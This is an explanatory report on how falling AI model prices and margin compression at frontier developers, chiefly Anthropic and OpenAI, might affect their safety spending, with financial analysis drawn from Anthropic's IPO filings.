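# Safety consequences of margin compression on frontier AI developers

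## Prices, margins and the two opposed views of their effect on safety

Margin compression is a fall in the share of revenue that a company keeps, which happens when prices drop faster than costs. In 2026 it became a serious worry for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They compete with Google, Meta and several Chinese companies. Customers can now swap many of these companies' models for one another, and prices have fallen steeply. People who care about AI safety (preventing harm such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or systems that escape their developers' control) disagree about whether this is bad. Some expect low prices to leave the more careful companies short of money and push them to hurry. Others expect low prices to stop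 a handful of firms from becoming too rich and powerful, and perhaps to slow them down.

### How a developer earns money, and how it stops

Developers price much of their output per million tokens, a token being a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Each sale has a serving cost, mainly the chips and electricity used to run the model. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after serving costs and other direct costs of sale. Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including salaries, research and the training of the next model. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI*, a 2026 study by the investment research company, compares training to building a factory and serving customers to running it. Developers pay for training before the model earns any revenue.

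A company's gross margin can stay high while its operating margin turns negative, as can happen when a drug loses its patent. Suppose a drug company sells a pill for $10 that costs $1 to make, and spends another $6 per pill on laboratories, trials and staff. Its gross margin is 90% and its operating margin is 30%. Some of that profit is monopoly rent, meaning profit above what a competitive market would allow, which the company earns because the patent keeps copies out. When the patent lapses, generic versions appear and the company has to halve its price to $5. Buyers now see identical pills and choose on price, which economists call commoditization. Gross margin falls only to 80%, but operating margin falls to minus 40% because the company still spends the $6. If the lower price tripled sales while total spending on laboratories, trials and staff stayed the same, however, the company's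 total profit would double.

Open-weight models are AI's equivalent of generic drugs. Anyone may download, run and modify their trained parameters, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The blogger Martin Alderson makes the same comparison in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, and reports that companies hosting open models generally charge less than 10% of the frontier price per token. Switching is also easy. Philipp Dubach (2026) points out in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that a company can switch models by changing two lines of code, while an airline passenger who wants another carrier has to rebook.

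Rivals don't have to wait for a patent to expire, so a developer can charge a premium only until they catch up. The best public estimate of that lead time comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall capability. The average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the estimate gave three months, so the lag has not clearly shrunk.

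The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026 an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and a September entry found about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The four-month estimate may also be too low in general. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But according to the post, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and inflate the gap.

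### How far prices have fallen

The cost of processing a fixed amount of text with AI of constant performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar figures in an AFP report that TechCentral.ie carried in October 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index for a similarly steep earlier drop, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, for performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

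These numbers hold quality fixed, so they track the current price of older capabilities. A customer who always buys the newest model does not get anything close to a 97% discount. The average price businesses pay is therefore a better guide to developers' income. That average has also fallen fast, but by less. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two such indexes. The index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54%, from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 to below $1 in October. The index from the corporate spending platform Ramp, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48% from a late-February peak of $1.22. The size of the drop depends on the edition of the data. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) uses Ramp's figures from a month earlier and reports a 41% fall from a March peak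 of $1.15.

Part of the pressure on margins came from open price-cutting. In June, Semafor's *AI price war begins* described the industry's first price war. At the time, Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* recounts that in July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released competitive models within eight days, with Meta and SpaceX charging a fraction of Anthropic's price. OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80% that month, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus line by 20% in September.

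Sources disagree about how much of the fall in prices has reached margins, and why. Morningstar thinks the worry is overdone. It puts gross margins on serving frontier models in the 80% range and estimates that serving costs have fallen along with prices. Price cuts need not reduce margins. Even Dubach, who is pessimistic about AI companies, notes that Amazon's cloud business has cut prices 134 times since 2006 and still reached a record operating margin of 39.5% in early 2025. However, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Morningstar's account of two profitable quarters does not cover that loss. The evidence on causes is also mixed. Silicon Data's head of research told Phillips that customers were moving work to open models, yet Roytburg reports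 that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. Another explanation is that AI agents, which work through long tasks, reuse a lot of stored text, and developers bill stored tokens at a much lower rate. A lower price does not compress margins if it reflects a lower cost of serving the token. The compression may therefore be smaller than the price charts suggest, or may have causes other than cheap rivals. For safety, the question is what follows if margins do shrink.

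### The squeeze view

One view, which can be called the squeeze view, is that falling prices weaken safety. When prices fall, a developer's revenue falls or grows more slowly than planned, while its chip bills stay the same. Managers then cut safety spending (the money, staff and computing power that go into preventing harm from the developer's own models) because it brings in little revenue that quarter. They also hurry releases, because a model that leads for only four months has to earn back its cost in that time. Meanwhile, customers gradually move to sellers that never spent much on safety, so even a developer that keeps up its safety work has less effect on how people use AI.

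Anthropic comes closest to holding this view, though it has stated only parts of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, commits the company to balancing shareholders' returns against a public-benefit purpose, the responsible development of AI. According to AFP, it warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow" and that the company's precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also reports a warning that the wider industry may not adopt similar measures.

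This supports the squeeze view less than it appears to. Anthropic warns that safety constraints could make it less competitive. The squeeze view needs the reverse, that becoming less competitive makes a company less careful, and that is an inference from Anthropic's warnings. Risk factors are also a poor guide to what a company believes, since lawyers write them to cover whatever might go wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long independent reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate. He does find one passage relevant to hurrying, in which Anthropic says it will not slow its development alone, only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

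Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the last step of the argument more directly in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, published by Anthropic. He wrote that developers can hardly apply guardrails to such models or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release. His case is about misuse and authoritarian governments, and he does not claim there that cheap rivals would shrink Anthropic's safety budget.

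Anthropic would gain a lot if policymakers accepted the squeeze view. It earns substantially all its revenue from AI, with no advertising or cloud business to support it, and anything that holds back cheap competitors helps keep its prices up. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) says closed-model companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. It also reports a charge by David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that entrench the largest firms. Amodei rejects this. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, opposes a ban, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A ban would protect American companies from competition, he wrote, "but that has never been my goal". OpenAI's position is less clear, because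 in July it joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about open models, then within days signed a letter defending them.

Some of the case survives a discount for self-interest. Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, is scathing about the motives on every side, but he accepts that regulators would find a stable group of large companies easier to certify, and that it helps to have a liable party to turn to when a model breaks into someone's system. (Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and he wrote in the first capacity.)

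### The restraint view

The opposing "restraint view" holds that thin margins help safety. Lower prices shrink monopoly rents, so the few firms that earn them have less money for lobbying, acquisitions and hiring, and less say over who may use AI and on what terms. Investors, expecting smaller returns, also put less into ever larger training runs, so stronger models arrive later and researchers get more time to learn how to control them.

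Supporters of this view also tend to hold only part of it. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Andy Konwinski, 2026) makes the argument about power and calls for a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons able to work at the frontier in the open. Nvidia's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, makes a milder version of the argument, that open-weight AI can "strengthen competition", mitigate risk and spread the benefits of the technology. Its first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI joined later. The letter does not promise slower frontier development, and several signatories would strongly oppose a slowdown.

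The claim about speed comes from the LessWrong writer jessicata (2024), who guesses in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* that open models, if anything, weaken the incentive to race, and sets out a simplified model of what a developer earns by spending more on training. Artzi gives a practical reason to take the idea seriously. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but somebody has to pay for the chips and energy that train a model, and if open developers are copying closed ones, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If closed developers' margins fall far enough, it is not obvious who would pay for further training.

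The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz agrees that open models keep margins competitive, but thinks competition speeds up innovation, and points to the whole industry redoubling its efforts to catch Anthropic's Fable. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said in July that lower margins for model developers are good for "every other AI layer", from power and chips to software. Baker was talking about profits, but his point complicates the restraint view. If cheap models lead to booming chip sales, the money has moved to other parts of the industry and the build-up has not stopped.

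Several people and companies on this side benefit from open models. The newsletter A Letter a Day explains Nvidia's funding of open models by noting that the rent closed developers collect is money not spent on Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face's business is hosting models that others share. Academics need open models for their research, as Artzi says of himself. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells businesses a platform for building on AI models, including open ones.

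### The links to test

Both views begin with a developer that has less money than it expected. They part over what it gives up, and over what its customers and investors do next. Each of these claims could be false without the others failing:

- A price cut lowers the developer's profit, and extra usage and cheaper serving do not make up the loss.
- The developer pays for safety out of what customers spend, so that investors' money cannot cover a shortfall.
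- Safety measures cost enough to matter when margins are thin, and managers cut them before they cut training or marketing.
- Close rivals and short leads push developers to test less and release sooner.
- Customers who leave over price go to sellers with weaker safety practices.
- Smaller rents reduce the influence of the leading AI companies, and do not simply hand it to chip makers and cloud providers.
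- Lower expected returns reduce investment in more capable models.

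## How a price cut reaches a developer's accounts

Four numbers determine a developer's operating profit: the price of a unit of output, the cost of serving it, the number of units sold, and the costs that stay the same however much the company sells.

Operating profit = (price − serving cost) × volume − fixed costs

Gross profit is price minus serving cost, multiplied by volume. It has to pay for fixed costs, which include research, salaries and training the next model. Most safety spending is also fixed, since testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether a thousand or a million customers use it. Monitoring customers for misuse is an exception, because its cost grows with use. A price cut lowers gross profit but does not change fixed costs.

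### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells 100 units at $10 each. Each unit costs $4 to serve, and fixed costs are $500, which leaves an operating profit of $100. Then rivals force the developer to halve its price. It now earns $1 on each unit instead of $6, so gross profit falls from $600 to $100. To get back to $600, it has to sell six times as many units. If its serving cost also halves, it earns $3 per unit and only has to double its sales. In general, to keep the same gross profit, the developer must multiply its sales by the old gap between price and serving cost divided by the new one.

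| Case | Price | Serving cost | Units | Gross margin | Gross profit | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $4 | 100 | 60% | $600 | $100 |
| Price halves | $5 | $4 | 100 | 20% | $100 | −$400 |
| Price halves, volume rises sixfold | $5 | $4 | 600 | 20% | $600 | $100 |
| Price and serving cost halve, volume doubles | $5 | $2 | 200 | 60% | $600 | $100 |
| Price halves, volume rises ninefold | $5 | $4 | 900 | 20% | $900 | $400 |
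| Price and serving cost halve, volume rises by half | $5 | $2 | 150 | 60% | $450 | −$50 |

The last two rows matter most for the safety debate. When volume rises ninefold, the developer's gross margin falls to a third of its earlier level, but its operating profit quadruples. When price and serving cost both halve and volume rises by only half, the gross margin stays the same and the company loses money. A developer has less to spend on safety only when its income falls, whatever happens to its margin. People who argue that low prices leave careful developers short of money therefore need to show that those developers' income fell, or at least that it fell short of what they had planned to spend.

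The effect of a price cut depends heavily on how much extra usage it attracts. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, expects total spending on AI to hold up even if prices fall by 90%, provided usage keeps growing as fast as it does now, TechCentral.ie reports. But his forecast covers revenue across the whole industry, and profit is harder to protect. If a developer spends 15 cents on serving for each dollar of sales, a 90% price cut would leave it charging 10 cents for something that costs it 15. New customers would then add to the loss until serving became cheaper.

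### What Anthropic's computing bill covers

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed look at a frontier developer's revenue and costs. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% the year before, according to The Indian Express (2026).

The $8.95 billion pays for every use of computing at Anthropic, so the 45% of revenue left after it is not the gross margin. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the total. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. By the article's estimates, free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, and training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion. Serving paying customers therefore took about 15% of revenue, leaving a gross margin of 85%,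 up from 12% a year earlier. After marketing and fees to the cloud platforms that resell Claude, Anthropic kept 66% of revenue.

The 85% figure is real, but it overstates how profitable the business is. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company has to keep paying for new ones to keep its existing sales, whereas a traditional software company can sell one product for years. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) counts half of research and development as a cost of sales, a share it calls arbitrary, and gets a gross margin of about 55.5%. In the identity, research is a fixed cost, but the company can't cut it for long without losing volume.

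Second, Anthropic has been short of chips. It told investors that demand exceeds supply and that it runs its computing as one shared pool, but it does not disclose how it divides the pool between customers and research. Tom's Hardware suspects that the shortage held serving costs down. If a price cut brings in more usage while chips are scarce, the company must either rent more at short notice or take them from research, so the extra usage costs more to serve than the average.

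### The price cuts of 2026

Anthropic's average serving cost is 15 cents per dollar of sales. As a rough guide, at that cost a 20% price cut, like Anthropic's in September, would take about 31% more usage to keep gross profit level. An 80% cut, like OpenAI's in July, would take 17 times the original usage, or five times if the serving cost also fell by 80%. The figures for the 80% cut are only illustrative, since OpenAI has not published a serving cost for the model it repriced.

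Anthropic says its September releases lowered customers' costs through lower prices and better efficiency "while preserving our margins". It puts the reduction at about 40% per task for Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5, and about 25% on typical workloads for Fable 5.1. Even if that is accurate, Anthropic's income could still fall. The same percentage margin on a 40% smaller bill yields 40% less money, so Anthropic would need 67% more tasks to earn what it earned before. It may well get them. In November it released Fable 5.2, which it again promoted for cost and speed, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes.

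Only one published figure measures the effect of price cuts on a frontier developer's revenue. It comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, which added third-quarter results. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion over the second quarter, to $16.96 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced that growth by about $600 million, a little over 3% of what the quarter's revenue would have been at the old prices. The true loss may be smaller, because some of the usage depended on the lower prices. The next quarter's figure could easily be larger, because the September releases affected a month of sales at most.

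Price cuts also explain little of Anthropic's swing from an operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amendment, in which Anthropic blamed the loss primarily on two other items: $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Still, the $600 million lost to price cuts is close to the size of the loss, so Anthropic would have roughly broken even with the same usage at the previous quarter's prices.

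The adjusted figures, which exclude stock-based pay and the donation charges, look like a mild version of the example above. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, while its adjusted operating profit rose slightly to $2.46 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Most of the margin compression came from expensive chips, and a smaller part came from cheap rivals.

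### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has published much less. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing and has since postponed it until 2027, so there is no public prospectus. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, which supplies its computing and owns part of the company.

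| | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (reported) | $13.07 billion | $34.0 billion | −$20.92 billion | −160% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $3.30 billion | −$2.14 billion | −184% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $16.98 billion | −$0.69 billion | −4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $17.52 billion | −$0.57 billion | −3% |

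Anthropic's operating margin in early 2025 was worse than OpenAI's for that year, but twelve months later Anthropic was close to breaking even. OpenAI's position may have changed just as much since 2025, so the table doesn't prove that it is the weaker business. OpenAI's 2025 accounts also predate the July price cut, so they can't show whether higher usage made up for it.

Net losses and run-rate revenue make developers' accounts harder to compare. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, which grew in value as the company did. OpenAI's reported net loss of $60.4 billion for 2025 also includes tens of billions in charges below the operating line. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last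 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve months of subscriptions. That run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, while third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $68 billion. Both figures are correct, but a price cut shows up in the run rate within weeks and in quarterly revenue only gradually.

### Why fixed commitments make a price fall more dangerous

The worked example assumed that serving costs fall when customers leave. But frontier developers increasingly sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips or data-centre capacity over several years whatever their sales. If the developer had signed such a contract at the starting point of the example, the $400 it spends on serving would be a fixed cost, bringing its fixed costs to $900. With 100 units sold at $10, its profit would still be $100. But if a cheaper rival took half of its customers, it would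 lose $400, compared with $200 if its serving costs were flexible. If it cut its price to win the customers back, it would earn less on each of them and still owe the same amount for the chips.

Published totals for Anthropic's financial commitments vary because they count different things. AFP counted at least $417 billion that the company owes regardless of its sales, which is almost 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026 and about six years at the third-quarter pace. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable. The amended prospectus put all purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, including leases that have not started. Roughly half of that falls due by 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated.

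Anthropic's near-term payments are a better guide to the danger than its total commitments. By November 10 the commitments had risen to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer. The $70.7 billion is more than four times third-quarter revenue. At the October run rate of $81 billion, a 13% fall in Anthropic's average price, with no extra usage, would leave annual revenue below the committed payments, before paying any salaries. This comparison shows scale and is not a forecast, because payments due in a year are not quite the same as costs booked in that year. Growth could also make it irrelevant. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports.

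Customers have made no matching promise. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based fees, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. It has tried to narrow the gap by offering large customers lower token prices in return for minimum spending over several years, which makes some of its revenue more certain. Revenue has also become less concentrated, with the five largest customers accounting for 21% in the third quarter, down from 36% in the first. But Meta, one of the largest customers, has been looking for ways to use Claude less as it builds its own models.

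Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. But Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of use, barring a serious breach by the supplier.

There is still a good argument for signing long-term contracts. In the third quarter, a developer with too few of them had to rent $5.0 billion of computing at short-term prices, and its margin fell. Long-term capacity is cheaper per unit, which lowers the serving cost and makes a price war easier to survive. A commitment therefore protects a developer if its volume keeps growing but hurts it if volume stalls. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which draws on a full reading of the prospectus, similarly concludes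 that Anthropic can pay easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially but could struggle if demand is close to saturation, because it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

Commitments can also push prices down further. Once a developer has committed to pay for its chips, an extra sale costs it almost nothing while some of them are idle, so it gains by selling at nearly any price. If several developers have idle chips at once, each has a reason to undercut the others. The industry was not in that position in 2026, when Anthropic could not get enough chips to meet demand. That could change from 2027, when much of the capacity on order is due to arrive. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

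A developer in this position cannot save money on most of its chips. It can still cut staff, marketing and research projects, including safety work. It can also draw on reserves. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the payments due over the following year.

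## Whether safety budgets are paid from revenue or from investors' money

A company with reserves as large as Anthropic's can lose money for a while without cutting anything. How much falling prices harm safety work therefore depends on whether revenue or investors' money pays for that work.

### Four sources of money

A developer can pay for safety work from sales, outside investment, a parent company's other businesses, or grants and government funds. The money is pooled, so nobody can say which source paid a particular researcher. But outsiders can work out how much of a company's costs its sales would cover.

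According to accounts summarised by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its operating costs in 2025, so it relied mainly on investors. Anthropic also relied mainly on investors in the first half of 2025, but a year later its revenue covered 96% of its costs. Those costs include pay in shares, which uses no cash, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. Anthropic's investors now mostly fund its future plans rather than its current operations.

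Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, calls Anthropic the first pure-play developer to list on a stock market, meaning the first that earns almost all its revenue from AI models. Google and Meta can also draw on their huge search and social media businesses, and xAI on the rocket business of its owner, SpaceX. A price war in AI models has little effect on Google's total income, so funding for its safety teams depends more on whether the parent company's managers still want to provide it than on its AI revenue.

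The Chinese laboratories are similarly split. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for models with revenue from online shopping, advertising and games. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have no such parent and depend on outside investors, so their position is closer to OpenAI's.

Grants once mattered more to AI developers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations, and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors would give. Today grants and governments mostly pay for safety work outside the companies, such as the model testing done by Britain's AI Security Institute and by METR, a non-profit evaluator. That work could continue if developers' margins collapsed, but it could not replace the developers' own work of building safeguards into their products.

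The sources also overlap. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC subsidiary together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its stock market listing, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Most of them make or rent out chips of the kind Anthropic uses. Google also sells a competing model, so its search advertising revenue now helps pay for safety work at both Google and Anthropic.

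### What safety work costs

Anthropic's accounts do not list safety spending separately. Tom's Hardware lists the three main costs in the prospectus as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Its figures imply that Anthropic spent roughly $11.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on everything except serving, partner fees and marketing. Most of that was research, and the total includes safety spending. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relays Reuters' reading of an earlier draft, reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research and called the returns on it unclear. Anthropic also warned investors that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled people.

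Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most useful figure, which is that safety received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company calls this conservative, because it classed work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. Only the 6% is safe to use, because reports disagree about what a second figure in the post, 12%, measures. The Business Times says it is safety's share of the research carried out by AI itself, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says it is AI-driven research's share of all research computing.

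Even the 6% is a share of chips, not money. Anthropic cautions that the share is a poor measure of total effort because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which was about to sell shares partly on its reputation for caution.

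These figures still allow a rough estimate. If safety took 6% of the $5.93 billion or more of computing that went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, it cost about $360 million, or 2% of revenue, before salaries. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), a Turkish report based on the company's filings, gives a staff of 5,300 in September, but the number working on safety is unclear. If it was 1,000, at $1 million each, which is probably too high, salaries and computing for safety would together cost about $1.7 billion a year. This estimate leaves out the computing used to monitor customers and applies data from one week in July to the six months before it, so it only indicates the scale of spending.

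Large pledges can give a misleading picture of safety spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on the economy and society. This research may be worthwhile, but it does little to prevent harm from Anthropic's own models.

### The case that current margins hardly matter

Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. In May 2026 it raised another $65 billion, which it said would support safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), more computing and new products, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). When it filed its prospectus in October, it had raised $141 billion in total and had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count.

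The November listing initially raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then used their option to buy more shares, which brought Anthropic's part to $91.6 billion. With the $26 billion from the seven technology companies, Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees.

The proceeds of the sale would pay for almost seventy years of safety work at $1.7 billion a year. Price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by $600 million, which is half of one percent of the sale. On these numbers, a manager who cut the safety budget because of a price war would be doing so by choice, and would save a trivial amount compared with the sale.

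The weak point in this argument is that nobody has set the money aside for safety. Anthropic's reserves and the new money together are more than three times the following year's payments to suppliers, but less than a third of its total commitments. Investors have given the company several years in which margins need not affect safety work, but after that it will need profits or more money from investors.

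Safety research also depends on much more expensive work. Anthropic has long argued that leading on safety requires building advanced models. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described this view as a paradox at the heart of the company. If Anthropic is right, a safety team is of little use without a much larger training budget, which falling margins could threaten first. Investors' money also pays for both safety and training, so a large share sale can protect the safety team while shortening the time it has to do its work. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

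OpenAI has less financial slack because its 2025 operating loss meant it needed investors' money just to keep operating at its current size. Investors' expectations about future margins therefore affect such a developer almost immediately.

### How falling prices reach a budget through the share price

Investors who buy shares are paying for profits they expect later. For a company whose profit grows at a steady rate, the standard formula is:

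Value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is what investors could earn elsewhere for a similar risk. Suppose they expect a developer to make a profit of $30 billion next year, growing by 8% a year, and their required return is 10%. Under the formula, the company is worth $1.5 trillion. If rivals' price cuts lower its expected profits by a tenth, its value also falls by a tenth. If investors trim their growth forecast from 8% to 7.5%, its value falls by a fifth, to $1.2 trillion. The same happens if the required return rises from 10% to 10.5%. No frontier developer has steady profits, so the formula can't value one, but it explains why small doubts about growth can change a developer's value so much.

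In May 2026, investors bought Anthropic shares at a price that valued the company at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In September its target for the listing was more than $2 trillion, but after an investor day on October 14, some attendees began to talk of $1.5 trillion. CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*, which carries Reuters' account, attributes the lower figure to slower revenue growth (45% in the quarter, after revenue more than doubled in the previous one) and the rapidly rising cost of financing AI. Investors were also selling technology shares generally that week, and The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade* also cites fears of a wider AI bubble. On November 18 Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

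In the formula, the investors' two reasons are a lower growth rate and a higher required return. Price cuts are not one of these reasons, but they did slow growth. Without the $600 million they cost, third-quarter revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of the final figure of 47%. Growth had been about 145% in the previous quarter, so price cuts explain around five points of a fall of nearly 100 points. Margin compression therefore affected the valuation, but it was a small part of what worried investors.

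The lower valuation still reduced what Anthropic raised. The shares it sold for $117.6 billion would have brought in about $157 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. The $39 billion difference is 65 times the third-quarter revenue lost to the price cuts. The $2 trillion valuation had been hoped for but not offered, so Anthropic didn't lose money it already had. But a developer with smaller reserves that sold shares in the same month could have lost a year of research funding to a change in investor sentiment.

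The share price swung widely after the sale. The first trade was at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). A few days later the price fell to about $73, according to *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) from CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site and not the strongest source. By December 4 the shares had closed at a record $126, on a day when several chip makers lost about 8%, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026).

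News reports count shares in two ways, which makes these swings harder to follow. According to Khaleej Times, the $83 price valued the company at $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued, and at $1.5 trillion including employees' options and unvested shares. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that Anthropic reached $2 trillion on its first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Those two figures appear to use different counts, which would exaggerate the fall. On either count alone, it was about 11%.

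| Point in 2026 | Share price | Value, issued shares only | Value, with options and unvested shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Low, late November | about $73 | just under $1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| November 30 | $98.85 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Close, December 4 | $126.00 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

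(The values after November 18 scale the sale-day figures by the share price.)

None of these later price movements changed how much cash Anthropic had. A company gets its money when it sells shares, and a later fall in the price affects only its next sale and the value of employees' shares. The effect on employees could reach safety work sooner. TRT Haber reports that 96% of Anthropic's employees held shares worth more than $1 million at the listing price, and quotes a share-data specialist who thinks the prospect of such gains kept people from leaving. A long fall in the price would make safety researchers easier to hire away. A rise could also lead some to leave, since rich employees can afford to quit.

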